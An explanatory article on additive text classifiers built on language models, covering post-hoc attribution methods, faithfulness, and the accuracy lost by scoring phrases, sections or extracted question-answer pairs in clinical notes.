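# Additive text classifiers built on language models, and the accuracy they give up for explanation

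## Text classifiers, explanations and additive models

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter separates spam from other email, and another classifier might estimate, from the note a doctor writes when a patient enters intensive care, whether the patient will die there. Developers now usually build text classifiers from language models, which are networks that have already learned the patterns of a language from large amounts of text. These classifiers are often accurate, but they return only a probability for each class and don't show which parts of the document produced it.

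An additive text classifier explains its output as part of its calculation. It divides the document into components (phrases, sections, or questions with their answers), scores each one separately, and adds the scores up. A component's contribution is the amount it adds to a class's score, and the list of contributions is the explanation. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) describes CALM, a model of this type for clinical notes. Whether the design is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy it loses compared with a language model that processes the whole text at once, and on whether the contributions really describe how the model reached its output.

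### How a language model classifies text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The weights depend on the tokens, so "pain" gets different vectors in "denies chest pain" and "severe chest pain".

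To make a classifier, developers keep the pretrained network as a backbone, which turns the text into a single vector $h$, and attach a head, a small final layer that turns $h$ into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Fine-tuning means training the backbone and head further on labelled documents, usually by minimizing the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For their black-box baseline, K and colleagues join all the components of a note into one sequence and fine-tune a language model on the whole sequence in this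 way.

The head is usually linear, so a logit is a sum over the coordinates of $h$, but those coordinates do not correspond to passages. Even the vector at a single position summarizes its token together with the token's context, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes. The calculation contains no number for the "medical history" section alone. Deleting the section shows how the output changes without it, but the change depends on what remains. If two sections mention the same cancer, deleting either one may barely change the output, while deleting both changes it a great deal.

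Attention weights govern how information passes between tokens, not how much each token matters to the answer, so they are not a ready-made explanation even though they are numbers attached to tokens. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared the weights with a direct measure of the joint effect that pairs of tokens have on the output. The correlations were weak and inconsistent, though the comparison was preliminary and covered only a few selected sentences.

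### Explaining a finished model

The classifier has no separate score for each passage, so researchers have developed methods that compute one after the model is finished. Such explanations are called post-hoc.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random sets of words from a document and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the few words with the largest coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism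 class.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose that the features of an input (here, its words) become known one at a time, and that each is credited with the change it makes to the expected output. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

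Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Twenty words have about a million subsets, so practical versions rely on sampling. They also often assume that features are independent, even though the words in a sentence depend on one another. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation required for long texts limits large-scale use.

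*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method follows a straight line from a neutral baseline input, which for text can be a vector of zeros, to the real input. Along the way, it accumulates the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. The resulting attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

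All of these methods produce a list of numbers to add up, much like the contributions of an additive model. Lundberg and Lee define a class of methods by that property. But the explanation is additive and the classifier is not, so each method involves choices about how to express the classifier's computation as a sum.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation can give different attributions for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each variable, because the output rises only when the second variable is raised, and each variable comes second in half of the orders. Neither answer is a mistake, and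 Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate online study, 86% of the responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule to settle the disagreement, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. For text, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, ran five explanation methods on a language model that sorted medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories, and measured the overlap between each method's 20 highest-scored tokens. The methods converged in well-defined categories but diverged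 where the model was uncertain, which is where a user would most want an explanation.

Part of the trouble is that a document with half its words blanked out may resemble nothing in the training data. Madsen and colleagues argue that the output then reflects how the model extrapolates and is little evidence of the role of the missing words. LIME also adds randomness, because its result depends on which altered copies of the document it samples, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

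*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that if a model has no interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Even an attribution of zero does not show that the feature has no effect on the output. The result is a worst case over all models in the class, and the proof concerns features with a continuous range of values, so it does not transfer directly to words that are merely present or absent. Still, it shows that satisfying such axioms does not by itself make an attribution trustworthy.

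### Faithful and plausible explanations

Post-hoc methods may lack faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish from plausibility. Researchers often conflate the two. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

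Asking people whether an explanation is good, or checking whether it helps them, doesn't measure whether it reflects how the classifier reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the classifier when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the classifier's calculation.

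Many researchers conclude that they should build models whose explanation is part of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs verification like any other. They cite attention, which researchers once considered inherently interpretable but later came to doubt. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

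### Generalized and neural additive models

Models that explain themselves by addition are much older than language models, and they come from tables of data, where each column is a feature. The simplest is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient. A generalized additive model replaces each of those products with a function that can take any shape:

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

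$E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. The link function $g$ converts it to a scale on which the features' contributions can sensibly be added. For probabilities this is normally the log-odds, the same scale as the difference between two logits. Each $f_i$ depends on only one feature, and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

As written, the terms are not unique. One could add 5 to $f_1$ everywhere, subtract 5 from $f_2$, and get identical predictions with different contributions. The usual convention is to subtract from each $f_i$ its average over the training data and add that average to $b$. The sign of a contribution then shows whether the term is above or below its average.

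Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models* (NAMs), made each $f_i$ a small single-input neural network, for instance with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and trained all the networks together. The plots of each function against its feature are, in their words, "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction".

Here is how one would read such a model for a single patient, with invented numbers and death in hospital as the outcome:

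| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | | −2.2 |
| Age | 81 | +0.8 |
| Heart rate | 72 | −0.3 |
| Creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) | high | +0.6 |
| Sum | | −1.1 |

The bias alone corresponds to a risk of 10%, and the sum to a risk of 25%. Without the contribution of age, the sum would be −1.9 and the risk 13%. Being 81 adds 0.8 for every patient of that age, whatever their other values, but the effect on the probability varies because contributions add up as logits, not as percentages. For a sicker patient whose other terms came to −0.8, the same 0.8 would raise the risk from 31% to 50%.

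For an additive model, many of the disagreements between post-hoc methods disappear. Any method that is complete and linear, as Bilodeau and colleagues define those properties, and that uses the training data as its baseline must return $f_i(x_i)$ minus its average, which is the zero-mean contribution in the table. One still needs the plotted function to see whether a higher heart rate would raise the risk, because a single contribution does not show this.

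When features are correlated, a linear model's coefficients no longer adequately show what each feature contributes, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The same concern applies to the curves in an additive model. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no user can be expected to follow a sum with hundreds or thousands of significant terms, even if it is exact.

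Additive models cannot represent interactions, where the combined effect of two or more features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The resulting loss of accuracy varies across tabular datasets. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, neural additive models predicted death in intensive care about as well as an unrestricted neural network, scoring 0.830 against 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a tree-based model with interactions reached 0.844. On Californian house prices, the additive models' error was about 14% larger than the unrestricted network's. A likely reason is that prices depend on location, and a function of longitude plus a function of latitude cannot single out one city.

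Additive models are usually fitted to columns of features, which text doesn't have. *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (Condor and Pardos, 2024) constructs them by hand for a school physics question. It takes 34 phrases and 28 key words from the grading rubric and, for each one, uses a language model to measure how closely any run of one to five words in a pupil's answer matches it. The 62 similarities are the features. On 1,313 answers, the additive model beat logistic regression and scored slightly below a fine-tuned language model. The gap with the language model was not statistically significant, but a test on so few answers could easily miss a modest difference. The method works only where experts can list in advance what matters. Additive text classifiers like CALM instead use the language model to score the passages themselves.

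### Measuring accuracy when positives are rare

Accuracy is a poor measure for tasks like predicting death, because a model that always predicts survival is right most of the time. Researchers instead use precision ($P$), the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall ($R$), the share of positive cases that the model flags. F1 combines the two at one chosen threshold as $2PR/(P+R)$.

The other two common measures need no threshold because they depend only on how the model ranks cases from most to least likely to be positive. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A random ranking scores 0.5, however rare positives are. AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. For a random ranking, precision stays at about the share of positives in the data, so the expected score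 is that share, such as 0.10 when 10% of cases are positive.

The same model can look very different on the two measures. Suppose that at some threshold a model catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, it flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, a precision of 47%. If only 30 die, it flags 24 correctly and 97 wrongly, and precision falls to 20%, although AUC-ROC is unchanged.

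Both situations occur in K and colleagues' tests. In their data on deaths in hospital, 1,020 of 9,773 test patients died, so random guessing would score an AUC-PR of 0.104. In their data on deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, 261 of 7,568 test patients died, so random guessing would score 0.034. An AUC-PR of 0.25 would be a little over twice chance on the first task and about seven times chance on the second.

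## Adding up scores for words and phrases

The oldest additive text classifiers ignore word order. A bag-of-words model represents a document by how often each word occurs in it, and has one coefficient per word. With two classes, the log-odds are

$$z = b + \sum_j \beta_j n_j$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs and $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. Logistic regression learns the coefficients by minimizing the cross-entropy. Naive Bayes obtains them by counting: $\beta_j$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in one class and its frequency in the other. Many versions replace the raw count with a weight called TF-IDF, which is larger for words that occur in few documents. In every version the words are the components, and a word's contribution is its coefficient times its count or weight.

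The word "good" therefore adds the same amount in "good" as in "not good". The usual remedy is to count n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words, so that the pair "not good" gets its own coefficient. But the number of possible phrases grows quickly with $n$. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words has $10^{12}$ possible trigrams, or runs of three (Singh and Gao, 2022, *Emb-GAM*). Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, has 8,530 training examples and 147,426 distinct trigrams, of which 93% occur once. A coefficient learned from a single sentence mostly reflects that sentence's label. A phrase that never occurs in the training data has no coefficient, so it usually adds zero to the score.

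### Phrase scores from a language model

Singh and Gao's solution is to compute the phrase scores from a language model instead of learning each one separately. They called the method Emb-GAM and later Aug-GAM, and Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, renamed it Aug-Linear. Fitting an Aug-GAM takes four steps:

1. Extract all the n-grams in a document, up to a length chosen by cross-validation (testing each option on held-out parts of the training data).
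2. Feed each n-gram by itself to a language model and average the vectors of its tokens into one vector, $\phi(x_i)$. The language model here is BERT, which dates from 2018 and has about 110 million parameters.
3. Add up the vectors of all the n-grams in the document.
4. Fit a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ to these sums, using the labelled documents and leaving BERT unchanged.

The result is a sum of phrase scores because the order of two additions does not matter. If $k$ runs over the coordinates of the vectors, then

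$$w \cdot \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \sum_k w_k \sum_i \phi_k(x_i) = \sum_i \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x_i) = \sum_i w \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

so the log-odds are $b + \sum_i s(x_i)$, where $s(x_i) = w \cdot \phi(x_i)$ is a single number for each n-gram. (With more than two classes, there is one $w$, and so one score per phrase, for each class.)

If an ordinary classifier averages BERT's token vectors and applies a linear head, its logit can also be written as a sum over tokens, but attention makes each term depend on the whole document. In Aug-GAM, BERT processes each n-gram separately, so $s(x_i)$ depends only on that n-gram.

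For the same reason, a phrase has the same score in every document. Once the model is fitted, one can compute and store the score of every n-gram in the training data, then classify documents without BERT by looking up their n-grams and adding the scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that the table of scores for a trigram model is about 1,000 times smaller than BERT, and that dropping the trigrams that occur only once would shrink it another tenfold.

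For an unseen phrase, one runs BERT on the phrase and multiplies the resulting vector by $w$. How far such a score can be trusted depends on the vectors, since for any two phrases

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert$$

If BERT gives "not very amusing" a vector close to that of "not very funny", the two phrases must get similar scores, even if only one of them occurred in training. The risk of overfitting is also lower, because the model learns only one weight for each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's vectors, while a bag of trigrams for Rotten Tomatoes needs more than 147,000 coefficients.

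### A worked example

For example, a model that uses n-grams of up to three words might score the film review "not very good". The bias is 0, positive scores point to a favourable review, and the numbers are invented.

| N-gram | Score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.9 |
| very | +0.2 |
| good | +1.1 |
| not very | −1.2 |
| very good | +1.6 |
| not very good | −1.9 |
| Sum | −1.1 |

The sum corresponds to a 25% probability that the review is favourable. The three single words alone would give +0.4, or 60%. Adding the two pairs makes the error worse, raising the sum to +0.8, or 69%, because "very good" without "not" is strongly favourable. Only the trigram brings the probability below 50%. If "not very good" had never occurred in training, a bag of n-grams with the same scores for the words and pairs would give 69%.

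These contributions are exact, but they overlap, which makes them harder to read than those of columns in a table. "Good" belongs to three of the six n-grams, so its full effect on this review is 1.1 + 1.6 − 1.9 = +0.8. A sentence of 20 words has 57 n-grams of up to three words, and a word in the middle belongs to six of them.

Singh and colleagues used the same phrase, "not very good", to compare Aug-GAM with LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP have to divide the phrase's joint effect among its three words, and their scores for a word change from one document to the next. Aug-GAM's scores are fixed for the whole dataset, so a person can inspect them, or correct a bad one, before the model classifies anything.

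### Accuracy compared with BERT

Singh and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: sentences from financial news and two sets of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2), all labelled by sentiment, and tweets labelled by emotion. The last row of the table shows BERT fine-tuned on whole texts.

| Accuracy (%) | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
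| Bag of n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| Aug-GAM, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Aug-GAM | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

On average, Aug-GAM closes a little under half of the gap between the bag of n-grams and BERT. With single words only, it is no better than the bag of n-grams, so the gain comes from BERT's ability to combine the words within a phrase. Aug-GAM gains almost nothing on the emotion tweets, probably because single words already indicate most emotions. On a fifth dataset, hate speech in tweets, Singh and Gao found that Aug-GAM scored slightly below the bag of n-grams, at 72.6% against 73.5%.

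The embeddings in these tests came from copies of BERT that other developers had already fine-tuned on each dataset. The labels therefore entered the model twice, once through $w$ and once through BERT, and getting these results requires first training the black box that the sum is meant to replace. With the original BERT, accuracy was 84.1, 78.1, 82.8 and 67.1% on the four datasets. That beats the bag of n-grams only on Rotten Tomatoes, and on the emotion dataset it is 22 points worse. Singh and Gao list the dependence on fine-tuning as a limitation. But with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, accuracy was higher without fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

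People have rated the sentiment of individual phrases from the reviews in SST2, so a model's phrase scores can also be checked against human judgment. Singh and colleagues fitted a model on single words and pairs and compared its scores with those ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 for the words and pairs the model had been fitted on, against 0.39 for an ordinary bag of pairs. For three-word phrases, which the model had not been fitted on, it was 0.71, against 0.49 for a bag of words fitted directly on three-word phrases.

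The second result is impressive for a model fitted without trigrams, but the trigrams were "unseen" only in the fitting of $w$. BERT had already been fine-tuned on SST2, whose 67,349 training items include many sentence fragments as separate examples, so it had probably processed many of those trigrams with a label.

### Bags of words and newer language models

The accuracies above are out of date because the language models at the top of the comparison have improved. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared linear models on TF-IDF weights with fine-tuned language models on 22 datasets, using macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over all classes. On SST2, logistic regression scored 79.1, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) 93.2, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 96.5.

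Cunha and colleagues put the average advantage of large language models over the older methods at about 7%, but in their table of scores, Llama 3.1 averages nearly 11 points above the better of the two linear models across the 22 datasets. The gap depends heavily on the task. It is less than one point for newsgroup posts sorted by topic (89.8 against 90.4) and for one set of scientific abstracts sorted by field (91.7 against 91.9), but 27 points for short questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for. A long document repeats the vocabulary of its topic many times, which gives a sum over words plenty of evidence. Word order matters more in a ten-word question.

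In several comparisons from 2026, the older methods look better, partly because the language model had no training on the task. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, recommend Naive Bayes wherever labelled data exist. Trained on about 10,000 labelled news articles, Naive Bayes using single words and word pairs sorted news by topic with 89.1% accuracy. A language model with 27 billion parameters, prompted without any examples, reached 89.0%, and one with 397 billion reached 84.8%. These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by adding up scores, because only Naive Bayes had the labels. When Sada and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model, it scored 93.3%. It also beat Naive Bayes by 5 points on newsgroup posts and by 9 on product reviews. Their recommendation is also based on speed, since Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per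 news article and the fine-tuned model took 42.

When labels are scarce, the prompted model can be much more accurate. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) trained logistic regression on TF-IDF weights with only 400 examples from the same news dataset. It scored 80.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 89.7% with no training examples. On a harder task with seven emotions, the scores were 31.3% and 38.7%, but the test sets had only 100 texts, so that difference could be due to chance.

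When the labels are unreliable, no classifier does well. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, sorted software bug reports into four levels of severity. Six classifiers on TF-IDF weights, not all of them additive, had macro-F1 scores between 0.430 and 0.489. Two prompted language models scored 0.305 and 0.321. After fine-tuning, models from the same two families scored 0.526 and 0.485, the latter just below the best TF-IDF classifier.

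*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, reports a macro-F1 of 0.868 for logistic regression on words, word pairs and short runs of letters, and 0.911 for a fine-tuned language model. On text from a different source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496.

None of these studies includes Aug-GAM, so they don't show how much a current language model would improve a sum of phrase scores. Singh and colleagues found that larger models tended to give better embeddings, but a better embedding can only help within an n-gram. The sum still misses interactions between words that are far apart. CALM scores whole sections of a document, so more of those interactions fall within a single component.

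### Passing uncertain cases to BERT

Singh and colleagues also tried a way to recover most of the lost accuracy without changing the sum. In their cascade, Aug-GAM classifies each document first. If the probability of the most likely class exceeds a threshold, the cascade keeps that answer. Otherwise, fine-tuned BERT classifies the document again. With a threshold of 80%, the invented review above would go to BERT, because the sum gives the unfavourable class a probability of only 75%.

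When the threshold left half of the cases to Aug-GAM, accuracy was on average 0.53 percentage points lower than with BERT alone. The loss is small because Aug-GAM's mistakes are concentrated in cases where its probabilities are close to even. On the half it kept, Aug-GAM was therefore about 1 point less accurate than BERT. Since it trails BERT by about 5 points on average over all cases, it must have been roughly 9 points behind on the half it passed to BERT.

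Sada and colleagues built the same kind of cascade from Naive Bayes and a large language model. For product reviews, passing 43% of the cases to the language model gave 97.2% accuracy, close to the language model's own 97.8%. For news topics, passing on 24% gave 89.6%, above both Naive Bayes (85.6%) and the language model (88.8%), although the 0.8-point lead over the language model is only four documents in a sample of 500. For newsgroup posts, Naive Bayes alone was as good as the language model, so the cascade added cost without improving accuracy.

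*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that its interpretable part handles. By that measure, Singh and colleagues' cascade is 50% transparent. The phrase scores are the exact calculation behind the answer for half of the documents. BERT answers the harder half, and the user needs post-hoc methods to explain those answers. Listing the phrase scores for these documents would explain why the sum was uncertain, but not why BERT answered as it did.

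## Dividing a document into components

An additive model gives each component one score per class, so its explanation cannot show the effect of anything smaller than a component. If the components are sections of a clinical note, the explanation can show that the physical exam raised a patient's estimated risk, but not whether the reason was drowsiness or a low oxygen level. When K and colleagues applied CALM to eight sections of admission notes, the two most influential were the history of the present illness and, more surprisingly, allergies. The contributions do not show why allergies ranked so high, because the model scores everything the doctor wrote under that heading as a whole.

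Larger components capture more interactions but make the explanation coarser. Merging two components replaces $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ with $f(x_1, x_2)$, which can be any function of the two texts, and leaves the explanation with one fewer line. Merging the whole document into one component gives the black-box baseline.

### From phrases to form fields

K and colleagues' admission notes come from van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*. They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and kept only the sections that doctors would know on admission. The resulting notes average 396 words and about 33 sentences, which gives a sense of scale for the main types of component:

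| Component | Usual size | Number | Meaning when read alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 1 to 3 words | 57 in a 20-word sentence | Depends on nearby words |
| Sentence | About 12 words in these notes | About 33 per note | Often depends on earlier sentences |
| Section | About 50 words in these notes | 8 per note | Mostly clear, given the heading |
| Form field | A number or a few words | Depends on the form | Clear only with the field's label |
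| Question and answer | A question and a short answer | The developer's choice (50 for CALM) | Mostly clear, because the question supplies context |

A document can be divided into sentences, but most sentences need context to be understood. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to edit Wikipedia sentences so that each could stand alone. Of 11,290 sentences, 31% needed no change, 60% needed an edit such as replacing a pronoun with a name, and 9% could not be fixed with small edits. Sentences in clinical notes are probably harder to edit this way, since Choi and colleagues found articles on medical concepts harder than those on popular subjects. A language model can rewrite the sentences, but each rewritten sentence then contains information from elsewhere in the document.

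Sentences also have no fixed role, so the fifth sentence of one note is unrelated to the fifth sentence of another. Sections, fields and questions recur across documents. Almost every note has a physical exam, and every copy of a form has the same fields. A model can therefore learn a separate function for each section, field or question, and a person can compare that component's contributions across patients. CALM uses components of this kind. Models that choose their own groups of words for each document don't have these recurring components.

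Notes are usually easy to divide at their headings, but incomplete headings can be ambiguous. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) divided about 300,000 discharge summaries from which an anonymization program had removed parts of some headings. A heading that began with "Discharge" and then a blank could introduce the patient's condition or destination. The order of the sections resolved most such cases, and people resolved another 5,461 by hand.

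Forms are already divided into fields, but the values in those fields can be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) had an expert check the research forms of ten cancer patients, and about 7.5% of the values staff had entered needed correction. Some text is also hard to convert into fields. Schwethelm and colleagues left the history of the present illness as free text because it was too varied, and it is one of the two sections that most influence CALM's predictions.

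### One note divided in two ways

Here is an invented admission note, divided into the eight sections that CALM uses:

| Section | Text |
|---|---|
| Chief complaint | Breathlessness. |
| Present illness | 81-year-old woman with three days of fever and worsening breathlessness. A scan last month showed new deposits in the liver. |
| Medical history | Lung cancer, treated in 2019. High blood pressure. |
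| Medications | Warfarin. |
| Allergies | Penicillin. |
| Physical exam | Drowsy. Oxygen saturation 86%. |
| Family history | Father had diabetes. |
| Social history | Lives alone. Stopped smoking in 2010. |

A language model could instead read the whole note and answer a fixed list of questions. The seven below are shortened versions of questions from K and colleagues' list of 50, and the answers are invented.

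| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Age? | 81 |
| Primary reason for admission? | Fever and breathlessness in an 81-year-old woman |
| History of cancer, including type and treatment? | Lung cancer, treated in 2019, now spread to the liver |
| Mental status? | Drowsy |
| Oxygen saturation? | 86% |
| Living situation? | Lives alone |
| Lactate level (a blood test)? | N/A |

The questions separate facts that the sections combine. Drowsiness and low oxygen now have their own contributions, and so does age, which was previously included in the present illness section.

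The answer about cancer, by contrast, combines facts from two sections of the note. The medical history contains a cancer treated years ago, and the present illness contains unexplained deposits in the liver. A model that sums scores over sections has to score each fact without the other. The extracting model inferred from both that the cancer has spread, which is likely but not stated in the note. An interaction between two sections has become a single component, and the explanation will present it as one fact about the patient.

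### How ClinStructor makes the questions and answers

The 50 questions come from a method that Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, developed before CALM. It has three stages.

A language model reads 1,000 admission notes, half of them from patients who died in hospital. For each note, it writes 20 questions whose answers should help to predict death, and gives each question a short name and an importance between 0 and 1. The prompt requires questions that apply to any patient, such as "What is the patient's age?" rather than "Is the patient older than 65?". The importance is the language model's estimate and is not calculated from patients' outcomes.

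This yields 20,000 candidates, many of them nearly identical. To group them, the method links any two candidates whose questions or names match exactly, apart from details such as capital letters. Candidates connected by a chain of links form a cluster, so two differently worded questions about age are grouped if both are named "patient_age". The method adds up the importance scores in each cluster, keeps the 50 clusters with the highest totals, and uses one question from each.

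Because the links depend on exact matches, some overlap remains. Karthikeyan K and colleagues report finding no duplicates in meaning, but the list produced with Qwen 2.5, a language model with 32 billion parameters, includes both "history of hospitalizations" and "history of previous hospital admissions". It also has separate questions about chronic conditions, chronic diseases and significant past medical conditions. This overlap matters in an additive model because the same illness can appear in several answers, and training may divide its effect among them in many ways without changing the predictions.

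In the second stage, a language model receives each patient's complete note and all 50 questions. It must answer from the note alone and write "N/A" if the information is missing or the question does not apply. About 40% of the answers from Llama 3.3 70B and about 50% of those from Qwen were "N/A", so a typical patient has 25 to 30 informative answers.

The third stage joins the 50 questions and answers into one sequence and fine-tunes a smaller language model on it to predict death. ClinStructor is therefore not an additive model. It shows which information the classifier received, but not how each answer affected the prediction. Karthikeyan K and colleagues suggested replacing this stage with one that scores each question separately and combines the scores, as CALM does.

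### How much the answers leave out

Since ClinStructor's classifier reads all the answers together, comparing it with a classifier that reads the full notes isolates the cost of extraction from the cost of summing. Karthikeyan K and colleagues made this comparison on 2,050 test patients, half of whom had died. The best AUC-ROC scores were:

| Extracting model | Trained on answers | Trained on full notes |
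|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.869 | 0.882 |

With Llama's answers, the classifier wrongly ranks a survivor above a patient who died in 14.0% of pairs, compared with 11.1% with the full notes. The gap is smaller with Qwen's answers, at 13.1% compared with 11.8%. Across all eight fine-tuned classifiers, using the answers instead of the full notes raised this error rate by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points, averaging 2.9, and the smallest classifiers lost the most accuracy. All eight were more accurate with the full notes, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance, although its exact size is uncertain.

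Most of the predictive information lies in a few answers. A classifier using Llama's answers scored 0.849 with only the ten highest-ranked questions, against 0.854 with all 50. One using Qwen's answers scored 0.741 with ten questions but 0.849 with twenty. Karthikeyan K and colleagues suggest that hundreds of questions might recover some of the loss, though the explanation would be much longer.

Questions from doctors might also do better, but there is little evidence of this. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that also checks samples of its answers and repeats poor extractions. Its features predicted whether prostate cancer would return with an AUC-ROC of 0.761, against 0.771 for features that doctors had defined and extracted by hand. Only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, so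 the study could not have detected even a fairly large difference.

### Faithful to the answers or to the note

Let $T$ be the full note and $a_i(T)$ the answer to question $i$. A sum over sections and a sum over answers are then

$$z = b + \sum_s f_s(x_s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad z = b + \sum_i f_i(a_i(T))$$

In the sum over sections, changing one section changes one term. In the sum over answers, each term depends on one answer, but each answer can depend on the whole note. Deleting the medical history from the invented note before extraction would change the answer about cancer and any answers about blood pressure or chronic disease. The contributions therefore show correctly how the model scored the answers, but not how much each passage of the note contributed to the score.

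A similar problem affects classifiers that first select a few words and then predict from those words alone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers have accepted such a selection as faithful if the selected words are provably the predictor's only input. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) objects that a powerful selector could make the prediction itself and pass it on through its choice of words. The words would then explain little unless the reader also knew why the selector chose them. ClinStructor's extracting model is less likely to do this, because it answers general questions and is not trained on which patients died. But some of its questions, such as "what is the patient's primary diagnosis?", still require a judgment about the whole note.

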